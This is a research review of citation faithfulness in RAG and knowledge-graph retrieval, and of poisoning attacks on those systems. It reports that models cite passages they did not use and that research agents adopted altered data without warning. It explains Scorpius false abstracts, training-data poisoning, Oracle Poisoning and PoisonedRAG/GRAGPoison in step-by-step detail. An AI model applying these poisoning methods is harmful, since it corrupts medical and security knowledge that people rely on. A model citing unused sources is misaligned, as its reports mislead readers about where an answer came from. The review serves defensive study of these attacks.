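In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the source also influenced the answer. Most early evaluations checked only correctness, which the researchers argued was not enough. A model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The researchers call this post-rationalization, and the output looks the same as when the model does use the page.

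To test for this, they used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They took a short cited phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without any factual context to a different document, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

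The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure comes from a test designed to provoke the behaviour in one model, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citations in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes, from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket.

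An early layer seemed to mark names that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about Uganda's capital. In later layers, this mark influenced whether the model gave a citation. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the components involved in citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

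This suggests that the model cites through a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, and they found the citation mechanism in one small model reading one document at a time. If other models work similarly, an answer about Tessel Bridge could cite a chunk that only mentions the bridge by name.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) estimates how often models cite sources they did not use. The study took a number or date that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value instead of the false one had relied on memory rather than the passages. The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.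 In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

The estimates depend on how the researchers edited the documents. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of the measured rate therefore comes from the model sensibly rejecting absurd dates. The researchers also found that their original procedure had left the true value visible in passage titles. Correcting this cut the same model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% when dates were moved by the standard 18 to 40 years.

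Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not tell which claims came from the model's memory and which came from the passages. Abbas and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary documents better than their test, where the edited passages contradicted the remembered values. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value. At least part of the failure came from the checkers missing contradictions that were in the text.

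Most of the claims did come from the passages, even when the model could produce the original value without them. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. In one answer, it dated the release of the first iPhone to June 29, 1967, and cited the altered text. As with the edited newspaper story, that citation is correct and faithful, but the answer is false. The larger Qwen2.5-14B also reported most of the false values, but in about a quarter of all cases it gave the original value as well and flagged that the source looked wrong, which gives the reader a warning that the citation alone does not.

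Models can also answer from memory when they search a graph. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) found that a capable model could still answer multi-hop questions when graph retrieval had missed the evidence, so a correct answer doesn't show that the search succeeded.

### Removing what an agent cited

An agent that explores a graph sees many names, links and neighbouring entities before it answers, but it cites only a few of them. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* tests whether those few account for the answer. It uses 30 multi-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. Twelve have a clear chain of evidence, twelve come with paragraphs that suggest plausible but wrong routes, and six require a comparison.

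The graph contained 1,815 entities and 1,692 relations from 275 paragraphs. The researchers built its core from the dataset's annotated facts, then added entities and relations extracted from the distracting paragraphs. The correct links were therefore present from the start, which is not guaranteed when a model extracts the whole graph.

The agent, which ran on Mistral-Small-4, could search for entities, list their neighbours, read chunks and community summaries, and submit an answer with citations. One stricter version had to submit its evidence for validation before answering, and another could cite only entities it had visited. A simpler system retrieved material from the graph once, without exploring. The researchers set aside five questions that the model could answer without retrieval, to reduce the influence of its memory. The unrestricted agent visited 11.9 entities per question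 on average and cited 1.9.

For each question, the researchers then altered the graph based on what the system had visited and cited and ran the system again. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 25. The fractional score is an average.

| Change to the graph | Unrestricted agent | Evidence before answer | Cites only visited entities | Single retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
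| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Random uncited material removed | 21 | 19 | 20 | 14.7 |
| Everything except cited entities removed | 17 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Whole graph kept, text readable only for cited entities | 18 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Text and descriptions of visited but uncited entities hidden | 18 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

Removing the cited entities cut the unrestricted agent's score from 19 to 9, while removing a similar amount of random material did not lower it. The agent therefore generally needed the evidence it cited, but six of the 19 originally correct answers stayed correct without it. For those six, the agent may have found the same facts elsewhere in the graph or partly remembered them.

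The two stricter agents needed more than the cited entities. When the graph contained only those entities, the agents' scores fell from 20 to 7 and from 18 to 6. When the researchers kept the whole graph but hid the text attached to uncited entities, the scores were 15 and 16, so the names and links of uncited entities must have helped.

In the bridge example, an agent might cite Tessel Bridge and the Northern Works Agency but leave out Halvard Engineering, the entity that connects them. Both citations would be relevant, but a graph containing only those two entities would have no path from the bridge to the agency.

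The evidence is much weaker for the unrestricted agent, whose score fell only from 19 to 17. Random removal changed 31% of its answers, compared with 40% when only the cited entities remained. A second run on the unaltered graph would show how much the answers vary by chance, but the published results don't include one. The stricter agents may also have had trouble following their rules in a nearly empty graph, and the experiment can't separate that difficulty from the loss of useful context.

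Even so, all four systems did somewhat worse without the entities they had visited but not cited. A planted entity could therefore steer an agent's search without being cited. The researchers used only unmanipulated documents, so they did not test whether this happens.

### What a path adds and what merging takes away

The best case for tracing answers through a graph comes from systems that compute the answer from it. In *GraphRAGProv*, a language model translates the question into a database query, and the database returns the answer with a formula listing the statements it used. Multiplication means that the answer needs both statements, and addition means that either would do. Suppose that a second directory, D1, also records Halvard's licence. If *a* is the inspection statement from A1, and *b* and *d* are the licence statements from B1 and D1, the formula for the licensing agency is

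a·b + a·d.

The formula shows that the answer would still follow if either directory were removed, but not if the newspaper story were. It also identifies which extracted statements produced the answer, because no language model writes the answer from retrieved text.

In a demonstration on 400 multi-hop questions, the system traced the answer to exact words in the sources for 311 and returned no answer for 73. The conditions were favourable, because each graph came only from passages that the test makers had marked as relevant, and the model had the expected answer while building the graph and the query.

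The traces also exposed mistakes behind correct answers. The system correctly answered that a film's director came from India, but the word "Indian" in the cited text described the film, not the director. It also gave the correct year that a game's publisher closed, although the query never established that the company had published the game. A trace cannot explain a missing answer in the same way. For one question, the graph stored a man's birth date under one node and his relation to his son under another, so the query found nothing.

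A complete record in the graph is also of little use if the reader receives only part of it. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) checked 21 findings that a system had derived from stock-market data. The evidence supplied with two of them omitted the trading-volume figures on which those findings depended.

Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG pass the material they retrieve to a language model, so the retrieved links show what the model could have used. Merging information from several passages also makes citations less precise. *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how precisely a reader can trace an answer to its source. Vector retrieval can point to a single paragraph, while LightRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG's local search usually point to several. Global search uses community summaries,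 so its answers can be traced only to a cluster of documents.

Their example is the gene APOE, whose entity lists sources pooled from many papers on Alzheimer's disease. An entity mentioned in only one paper is as easy to trace as a retrieved passage. This ranking is a judgement based on how the systems work. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often their citations were right.

Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*. They gave vector retrieval and a graph-based system the same documents and the same model to write the answers, then scored each answer's citations against the correct sources using F1. This score combines precision, the share of citations that are correct, with recall, the share of correct sources that the answer cites. They used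 two document collections, one of 1,132 invented requirements for aircraft software and one of Wikipedia passages from MuSiQue.

| Questions | Vector retrieval, citation F1 | Graph-based retrieval, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft requirements, one link | 0.757 | 0.751 |
| Aircraft requirements, two links | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| Aircraft requirements, three or more links | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| Wikipedia, two facts to join | 0.742 | 0.841 |
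| Wikipedia, three facts to join | 0.415 | 0.632 |
| Wikipedia, four facts to join | 0.277 | 0.463 |

The graph helped most when an answer depended on several documents, because following links found sources that vector retrieval had missed. On the Wikipedia questions, the original graph linked only passages from the correct evidence. Akarsu and colleagues therefore repeated the test after adding links between irrelevant passages. The graph-based system's scores fell by 0.02 to 0.09, but it still scored higher.

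Akarsu and colleagues report that only 12 to 23% of the material retrieved from the graph was relevant, but 48 to 65% of the citations in the answers were correct. An evaluation that treats everything retrieved as cited would therefore rank the graph last. Akarsu and Özdemir (2026), in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, instead report the 12 to 23% as the precision of the answers' own citations, and conclude that the graph-based system cites far too much. The first account is more credible because it gives separate figures for retrieved and cited sources.

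This comparison supports the claim that links help a system cite the right documents. It does not test the effect of merging, because the system followed ready-made links between documents and used no merged descriptions or community summaries. It measures whether the citations were correct, not whether the sources influenced the answers.

Akarsu and colleagues had language models judge whether the retrieved material supported each answer, but the verdicts were unstable. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 items again eleven weeks later, only 56% of its verdicts matched the earlier ones.

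### Whether people catch the errors

No study appears to have shown two groups of people the same wrong answers, one group with a graph path and the other with retrieved passages, and counted how many errors each group caught. Nasir and colleagues say that the benefit of their system to human auditors remains untested.

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test that used a graph, reported in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*. They watched 14 practitioners use a tool that turns questions into graph queries and draws the path each query takes. They included questions that the tool tended to get wrong and warned participants that it would make mistakes.

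Participants still trusted the tool too much, and the study shows that a clear path can make a wrong answer more convincing. Those who knew knowledge graphs well tended to believe an answer when the diagram of the query matched what they expected, and one was certain of the result before running the query. Seven of the 14 participants opened linked sources to confirm answers, and four accepted answers without checking. The tool used existing graphs, mainly Wikidata and a cybersecurity database, so participants did not see merged descriptions extracted from documents. The study also did not compare the tool with vector retrieval.

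Retrieved passages don't make checking easy either. In a user study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated how useful different kinds of source evidence were for validating a model's answers. When the passages from ordinary retrieval were insufficient, participants often went back to searching the document by keyword. The usefulness ratings may not match how many mistakes the evidence helped people find.

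People can also misjudge where an error came from. Abbas and colleagues showed three graduate students the question, the edited passages and the model's answer for 120 cases, and asked whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic label in 20 cases. In 18 of these, the label was "passages" and the students chose "memory", although in 15 of them the model's output also included an objection to the passage it followed. The researchers think people read a plainly false answer as the model's own error, even when it repeats a false source.

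## One false abstract in a graph of medical papers

A citation can lead a reader to a genuine source that contains a false statement, as with the newspaper story that someone edited to name Ostrand Surveys. In medicine the sources are research papers, and an attacker can upload one to a preprint server, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that shows such a paper can corrupt a knowledge graph built from the literature. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the graph itself. In the study's attack, called Scorpius, the attacker can only add a paper, and wants to make a drug look promising for a disease.

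The system they attacked ranks drugs by how likely each is to treat a given disease, and scientists use the ranking to choose what to investigate. Unlike Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, it does not use a language model to answer questions. Attacks on systems that answer in prose came later.

### How the graph ranks drugs

The graph came from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers in Medline, a database of medical literature. It contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Software found their names in each sentence, analysed the grammar connecting two of them, and looked up which relation that wording usually expresses. When papers expressed different relations between the same two names, the graph kept the most common one. This gives established links some protection, but Scorpius adds links that the graph doesn't have yet, so there may be no competing relation to outnumber them.

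A separate model then assigns a vector to every node and every type of relation. It adjusts the vectors until the links in the graph score high and other combinations score low. In DistMult, one of three such models in the study, the score for drug *u* treating disease *v* is

score(u, r, v) = Σᵢ uᵢ rᵢ vᵢ,

where *r* is the vector for "treats". The software scores every drug for the disease and sorts the results, so the most promising drug ranks first.

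Adding a link can also change the scores of other links, because the model fits the new link by moving the vectors of both its nodes, and every other score involving either node uses those vectors. Suppose a model of this kind ranked firms by how likely they were to have inspected Tessel Bridge, and someone planted a document stating that the Northern Works Agency had licensed Ostrand Surveys. Ostrand would now share a neighbour, the agency, with Halvard Engineering, the real inspector. Ostrand's vector would tend to move closer to Halvard's, and Ostrand could rise in the ranking even though the planted document never mentions the bridge.

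Such a ranking is hard to trace to its sources. The graph can record which paper supports each link, but a drug's position depends on vectors that the model fitted to all the links together, so it can't be attributed to a few papers.

### From one link to one abstract

Yang and colleagues first added a single false link between the drug and the disease directly to the graph. The share of drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share in first place rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. All three ranking models were vulnerable, but ConvE was the least vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to its sharing many parameters across nodes and links.

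A real attacker must get the software to extract the link from text. To test this step, the researchers took 2,000 random drug-disease pairs that had no link and swapped their names into real abstracts. Each of four extraction programs found a link for at least 30% of the pairs. When the researchers replaced 60% of the words, the abstracts no longer read like human writing, but each program still found a link for at least 20% of the pairs.

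Scorpius produces readable false abstracts. It first chooses which link to plant, from the possible links among 20 nodes near the drug and 20 near the disease. For each link, it estimates how much the link would help the drug and how plausible it looks beside the rest of the graph. It converts both estimates into probabilities, multiplies them, and picks the link with the highest product. That link need not join the drug to the disease, so someone searching for papers that name both might never find the false one. ChatGPT then writes an abstract around a sentence that expresses the link, and BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites the abstract.

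One such abstract, mixed in with the 3.8 million real ones, moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The attack success rate here therefore measures changes in rank rather than wrong answers. The researchers tested 400 pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs mentioned most often in Medline with five random diseases.

The 71.3% for planting an abstract and the 64.3% for adding a link directly aren't comparable enough to show which method works better. The 64.3% covers all the drugs in its test, while the 71.3% seems to cover only pairs that already ranked in the top 1,000, roughly the top 6% of drugs. Yang and colleagues also don't say which setting of their defensive filter the 71.3% applies to, and the setting made a large difference.

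Promoting a drug for every disease at once was harder. For this the researchers used PageRank, which rates a node as important if other important nodes link to it. A new link from node *u* raises the drug's score in proportion to

PR(u) / (O(u) + 1),

where PR(u) is the importance of *u* and O(u) is the number of links that already lead out of it. The most useful link for an attacker therefore comes from an important node with few outgoing links. Among the ten drugs that gained most when the researchers added links directly, four reached the top ten with only four links. Additional links stopped helping after about ten. Planted abstracts fell further behind direct links in this test than in the test on single diseases.

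### Why rare drugs move most

Rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones, and so were new drugs, which the researchers simulated by deleting all of a drug's links before the attack. They give no reason, but the way the model learns suggests one. It fits a drug's vector to all of the drug's links, so if a drug has *n* genuine links, a false one makes up

1 / (n + 1)

of the total. That is half for a drug with one genuine link, 9% for a drug with ten (about the average for a node in this graph), and 1% for a drug with 99. For a new drug, the false link is the only positive evidence the model has. If this explanation is right, the headline result understates the danger to obscure drugs, because it comes from the 80 most common ones.

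The same reasoning applies to whole regions of the graph, because where few papers connect the genes and diseases, few links constrain their vectors. Yang and colleagues found that larger graphs resisted the attack better when they compared sizes from 20,000 to 60,000 nodes. They made the smaller graphs by removing the least connected nodes while keeping every drug, so a drug could only lose links as the graph shrank. Resistance also improved when they added links from PrimeKG, a biomedical graph with ten types of node. But at 120,000 nodes, the largest size they tried, one abstract still raised rankings strongly when the filter was lenient.

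Rarity may not help an attacker in the same way against Microsoft GraphRAG, because its local search favours relations attached to well-connected entities.

### Better sources and stricter filters

To compare types of source, Yang and colleagues built a second graph from a year of papers on the preprint server bioRxiv. It had 15,142 nodes, and they cut the Medline graph to the same number. When the attack promoted a drug for one disease, the preprint graph was easier to poison than the Medline graph at every filter setting. When the attack promoted a drug for all diseases, this was true only at the lenient setting.

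The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. It may also come from the number of links, because they matched the graphs by nodes and not by links. One year of preprints probably supplies fewer links per node than millions of Medline papers do, and a sparser graph would be easier to poison whatever the quality of its papers. The researchers also added the false abstracts to each collection themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often peer reviewers would have stopped them. Still, an attacker can get a false abstract onto a preprint server far more easily than into a journal, and operators who include preprints accept that risk unless they give less trusted sources less weight.

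The strongest defence in the study was a filter that scores each link from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the rest of the graph. The filter excludes links at or below a threshold from the ranking. The 2023 preprint by Yang and colleagues gives thresholds of 0.3 for the lenient setting, 0.5 for medium and 0.7 for strict. To calibrate the scores, the researchers compared the graph's links with an equal number of random links that were not in the graph.

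This was a demanding test of the filter, because Scorpius could use information about how it worked to discard any link it would catch. Drugs still rose substantially in the rankings at the lenient and medium settings but much less at the strict one, which also removed many genuine links and made the rankings worse. A filter based on how well links fit existing knowledge may treat the first report of a real treatment much like a false one, which matters because scientists use these graphs partly to find treatments that nobody has reported.

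Checking the text instead of the links worked poorly. The researchers had GPT-4 judge whether each abstract was harmful, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed under the strict setting. Human evaluators could not easily tell the false abstracts from ones people had written. Newer models might do better than GPT-4, but a fluent abstract is little evidence that the experiment it describes took place.

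### Graphs as fact-checkers

Some researchers use a biomedical graph as a safeguard against false text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on the text more likely to repeat medical errors. But the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

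As a remedy, they compared the models' outputs with the relationships stored in a biomedical graph. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The 91.9% is the recall, so the two figures together give the precision, here the share of warnings that were right:

precision = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80.

So about one in five warnings was a false alarm. That may be acceptable if a clinician reviews the warnings, but it would be a nuisance in a system that blocks text automatically.

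The method assumes the graph is correct. If a graph wrongly recorded Ostrand Surveys as the firm that inspected Tessel Bridge, a checker that relied on it would approve the false statement and could flag the true one. The 91.9% figure therefore applies to false text checked against a correct graph, and doesn't measure how the method performs when the graph is also wrong.

Many biomedical graphs are built from the literature, as the one in the Scorpius study was, and a false paper could enter both a model's training data and the graph used to check the model. The check would then accept the false claim the attacker wanted to spread. The attacker would have to plant that exact claim, since a nearby link that only improves a drug's rank would not make a false statement match the graph. The name-swapping test suggests that this is often possible, because a single altered abstract created a direct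 link for at least 30% of the pairs. Planting a claim would be harder in a graph that experts compile by hand than in one that software updates from new papers.

This matters because the clinical guidance in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that developers and health systems evaluate model outputs against biomedical knowledge bases, among several other safeguards. It also recommends checking the provenance of retrieved material, and it makes sense to check the provenance of what is in the knowledge base too.

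A corrupted reference can also make people or software doubt good evidence. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this with datasets instead of graphs. They altered public datasets and let AI research agents find the altered copies online. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final report contained the false findings without any warning. Some agents that retrieved both versions questioned the methods behind the original and accepted the altered one.

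In another experiment, the researchers had agents audit each dataset's origins, look for statistical anomalies and compare it with related datasets. With these checks, no run ended with an unflagged false conclusion. Inconsistency with other datasets was one of the best predictors that an agent would rate the altered dataset as high-risk. Similarly, it could help to compare a graph used for checking with sources that did not contribute to it.

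### Incidents outside the laboratory

Companies already use such graphs to look for drugs. Yang and colleagues mention Standigm ASK, which was used to search for treatments for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and argue that poisoning could affect such work. They report no attacks on these systems.

In one real case, planted papers misled deployed AI systems. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server in early 2024. Her team did this as an experiment. According to the blog Legal Insurrection (2026), major chatbots were describing the condition as a real diagnosis within weeks, although the papers contained notes admitting that the work was invented. The account does not mention knowledge graphs.

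*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that corrupted a graph in actual use. The graph has 42 million nodes describing software code and supplies facts to AI agents that help programmers. The researchers wrote false entries straight into the database, without planting any documents. Three invented nodes were enough to make an agent conclude that the code had protection against a common kind of attack on databases, when the protective function did not exist. Five of the six scenarios required 19 new nodes in total, which the researchers removed afterwards.

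The researchers also tested nine models from three companies. When the question pointed the models to the false security claim, they accepted it in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. In the sixth scenario, the researchers changed the properties of a genuine node instead of creating a new one, so its origin looked legitimate. Making the database read-only for agents blocks this route, but it would not stop a false document from entering during normal graph construction.

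None of these works reports an outside attacker corrupting a deployed knowledge graph by planting documents. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues classify earlier attacks of that kind as laboratory work, and the only related attack they list as occurring outside the laboratory plants lasting instructions in an AI assistant's memory. In July 2026, Gyevnár and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed the scenario they describe. Neither paper surveys incidents, and the operators of a poisoned graph might not notice a single false link among millions, or might not disclose it if they did.

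## False relations shared by many questions

The false abstracts in the Scorpius study moved drugs up a ranking. In a system that writes answers, an attacker wants to change the answer to a particular question. Researchers first developed attacks of this kind against vector retrieval. Liang and colleagues tested the best-known one, PoisonedRAG, on graph-based retrieval and found it less effective. They then designed an attack for the graph, in which one false relation corrupts the answers to several questions.

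### An attack written for vector retrieval

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer and can add a few short texts to the collection. The attacker cannot read the other documents or query the system's language model. The paper cites an estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which suggests that an attacker could realistically get a few texts into a public source.

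Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text's vector is close enough to the question's for the software to fetch the text. The generation condition is that a model reading only this text gives the attacker's answer. The two conditions conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each text two parts, one for each condition. A language model wrote the false part, about 30 words long, usually within three attempts. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question as the other part. Attackers who know the retriever's internal parameters can tune this part more finely, but they gained little from doing so.

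When an attacker planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 of 100 target questions from Natural Questions. Across eight language models, the success rate ranged from 88 to 97%. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% of the questions correctly. Its ordinary mistakes could add to the success rate only by coincidence, because an attack counted as successful only if the output contained the attacker's chosen answer.

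The question and the false statement in the planted text both contributed to the attack's success. When the researchers planted only the question, the system retrieved it every time, but just 3% of the attacks succeeded. When they planted only the false statement, 69% succeeded, which was still lower than with both parts, because fewer than half of the retrieved texts were planted. On HotpotQA, however, the false statement alone worked every time.

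The attacker planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five, of which 96% on average were the attacker's, so the model seldom received a correct source. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. An attack that depends on outnumbering correct texts should be less effective against a system that merges repeated statements.

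### What the graph filters out

Liang and colleagues ran the PoisonedRAG attack against vector retrieval and graph-based retrieval, and counted any wrong answer as a success for the attack. On MuSiQue, the attack succeeded 88.4% of the time against vector retrieval and 57.6% of the time against graph-based retrieval. On cyber-security questions, the rates were 97.4% and 68.4%.

They propose two causes. During extraction, the model that builds the graph tends to leave out claims that have little connection to anything else. Local search also tends to select well-connected entities, and a planted claim usually starts with few connections.

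Suppose an attacker plants five short texts, each consisting of the question about who inspected Tessel Bridge and a claim that Ostrand Surveys did. Vector retrieval may fetch all five. An extractor gets no triple from the question but may record the claim. If it does, the software merges the five copies into one link between Ostrand and the bridge. Halvard Engineering, which has other links, then ranks above Ostrand. Merging probably contributes because it removes the advantage of repetition, though it isn't one of the two causes that Liang and colleagues propose. Repeated claims still add to the link's weight, but local search ranks by connections.

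This filter favours whatever has many connections, whether true or false, so a true fact that only one document reports is at the same disadvantage as a planted one. Some of the resistance to poisoning may come from the same omissions that left about a third of the correct answers out of the unattacked graphs tested by Han and colleagues. The resistance is also partial, since more than half of the attacked questions still received wrong answers.

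Tang and colleagues also found that, on the same HotpotQA questions, several of the earlier attacks they tested reduced the precision and recall of answers much less with a graph than without one. Their main system, KG2RAG, finds passages by vector similarity, follows the triples linked to those passages to find more, and gives the model up to ten passages. Across three question sets and three retrievers, PoisonedRAG lowered KG2RAG's F1 score by an average of 5.1 points with one language model and 7.0 with another.

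The losses varied widely around the averages. With Llama 3 8B, the loss was about 11 points on MuSiQue, where the clean score was only about 25, and less than one point on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The protection also depended on how the system used its graph. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG lowered KG2RAG's score by between 3.3 and 4.2 points with this model. Tang and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing passages from the same extracted graph. One spreads relevance outward from the retrieved entities, much as HippoRAG 2 does, and the other chooses passages through reports on communities. The attack lowered the scores of these versions by 13.4 and 15.8 points.

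These results are better evidence about retrieval than about extraction. Tang and colleagues applied every attack at query time and reused existing graphs where they could, so some planted passages may never have gone through extraction. The system also still found the genuine evidence. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, its score for retrieving the supporting sentences rose slightly under PoisonedRAG, while its answers got worse. The model evidently received both true and false passages and sometimes followed the false ones.

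The study mainly aimed to compare attackers with three levels of access. The weakest sees which passages the system retrieves and replaces up to five words in a user's question to push the relevant passages down the list. The second also knows the retriever's parameters. The third can also delete 5% of the triples in the graph assembled for the question, starting with those that connect documents. On HotpotQA with one of the retrievers, the answer score fell from 52.3 to 37.6 with the weakest attacker, 26.2 with the second and 23.7 with the third.

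Most of the damage came from the altered question. With another retriever, deleting triples alone lowered the score only from 55.8 to 52.8. But some of the altered questions may have changed in meaning. The researchers required the vectors of the old and new wording to have a similarity of at least 0.8, which a question with a changed name or date could satisfy.

### Choosing the relations to falsify

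The graph attack by Liang and colleagues, GRAGPoison, starts from a set of target questions. PoisonedRAG needs separate texts for each question. In a graph, however, questions about different things often pass through the same relation, and falsifying that relation can affect all of them. Three questions about the bridge documents show the overlap:

1. Which agency licensed the firm that inspected Tessel Bridge?
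2. How many people work for the firm that inspected Tessel Bridge?
3. In which town does the agency that licensed Halvard Engineering have its office?

| Relation | Questions that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Halvard Engineering – inspected – Tessel Bridge | 1 and 2 |
| Northern Works Agency – licensed – Halvard Engineering | 1 and 3 |
| Northern Works Agency – has its office in – Port Ellery | 3 |

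Finding the fewest relations that affect every question is a set-cover problem. If Q is the set of target questions, R the set of relations, and Q(r) the questions that depend on relation r, the attacker wants the smallest selection S from R for which

⋃ Q(r) = Q, taken over all r in S.

No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, so GRAGPoison uses a greedy method. It picks the relation that covers the most questions, removes those questions, and repeats until none remain. In the example, the inspection and the licence tie with two questions each. If the attacker picks the inspection first, only the third question remains, and either of the other relations covers it, so two false relations cover all three questions.

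The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest selection, but mathematicians have proved a limit on how far it can miss. If no relation covers more than *d* questions, it needs at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

times as many relations as the best solution. For *d* = 10, that is just under three times as many. The attacker still has to guess the relations, and a wrong guess, such as a relation that the graph doesn't contain or that the answer doesn't need, wastes the text written for it.

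### A competing relation and its supporters

For each selected relation, GRAGPoison adds a competing relation that covers the same subject matter but names a different entity. Against the record that Halvard inspected Tessel Bridge, the attacker would add one naming Ostrand Surveys as the inspector. Suppose the trade directory also has a genuine entry, B2, which lists Ostrand as having twelve employees and a licence from the Coastal Roads Office. If the system uses the false relation, its answer to the first question changes from the Northern Works Agency to the Coastal Roads Office, and its answer to the second from forty people to twelve.

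Both of those wrong answers come from B2, which is accurate, and neither appears in the planted document. A reader who checks only the licence citation will find a genuine record of the wrong firm's licence. The graph's path would help here if the reader also opened the source for its first link, the planted document.

A new relation may rank too low for the system to retrieve it. The attack therefore also adds supporting relations, which connect the false entity to others and raise its degree, the number of links it has. Microsoft GraphRAG keeps a combined degree for each relation:

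score(*u*, *v*) = degree(*u*) + degree(*v*).

Suppose that in a larger collection Halvard has six links, including the one to Tessel Bridge, and Ostrand has only the link to its licensing office. The bridge has one link before the attack.

| Stage | Links: Halvard | Links: Ostrand | Links: bridge | Score of true relation | Score of false relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | – |
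| False relation added | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Five supporting relations added | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

The bridge's links count equally towards both scores, so the false relation ranks higher once Ostrand has more links than Halvard. An attacker needs only a few supporting relations to outrank a firm that the documents barely mention, but many to outrank a famous one. However, local search adds relations in rank order until it reaches its length limit, so in a small graph both the true and false relations would enter the prompt and the model would have to select one. Other attacks try to make the model select the false one, for instance by presenting it as more recent.

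In the final step, a language model writes a coherent narrative that contains the false relation and the relations that support it. The text must read naturally and state these relations clearly enough for the extractor to record them.

### Results against the graph

The table compares the two attacks on graph-based retrieval. Any wrong answer counts as a success, and the last two columns give the average number of tokens of planted text per target question.

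| Questions | Success: PoisonedRAG | Success: GRAGPoison | Text: PoisonedRAG | Text: GRAGPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154.2 | 104.7 |
| Medical | 58.9% | 75.8% | 164.8 | 133.0 |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138.4 | 116.5 |
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148.3 | 122.3 |

GRAGPoison succeeded more often on all four sets, by about 17 points on the geographic and medical questions and about 30 on the MuSiQue and cyber-security questions. On those last two sets, its success rate was within about a point of PoisonedRAG's against vector retrieval, so the graph's apparent protection had almost disappeared.

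The saving in text was smaller. On the geographic questions, GRAGPoison used about 68% as much poisoning text as PoisonedRAG, a saving of 32%, though Liang and colleagues describe it as 68% less text. On the other sets it saved between 16 and 19%. Sharing relations reduces the number of texts an attacker needs, but each text must also contain supporting relations, which reduces the saving.

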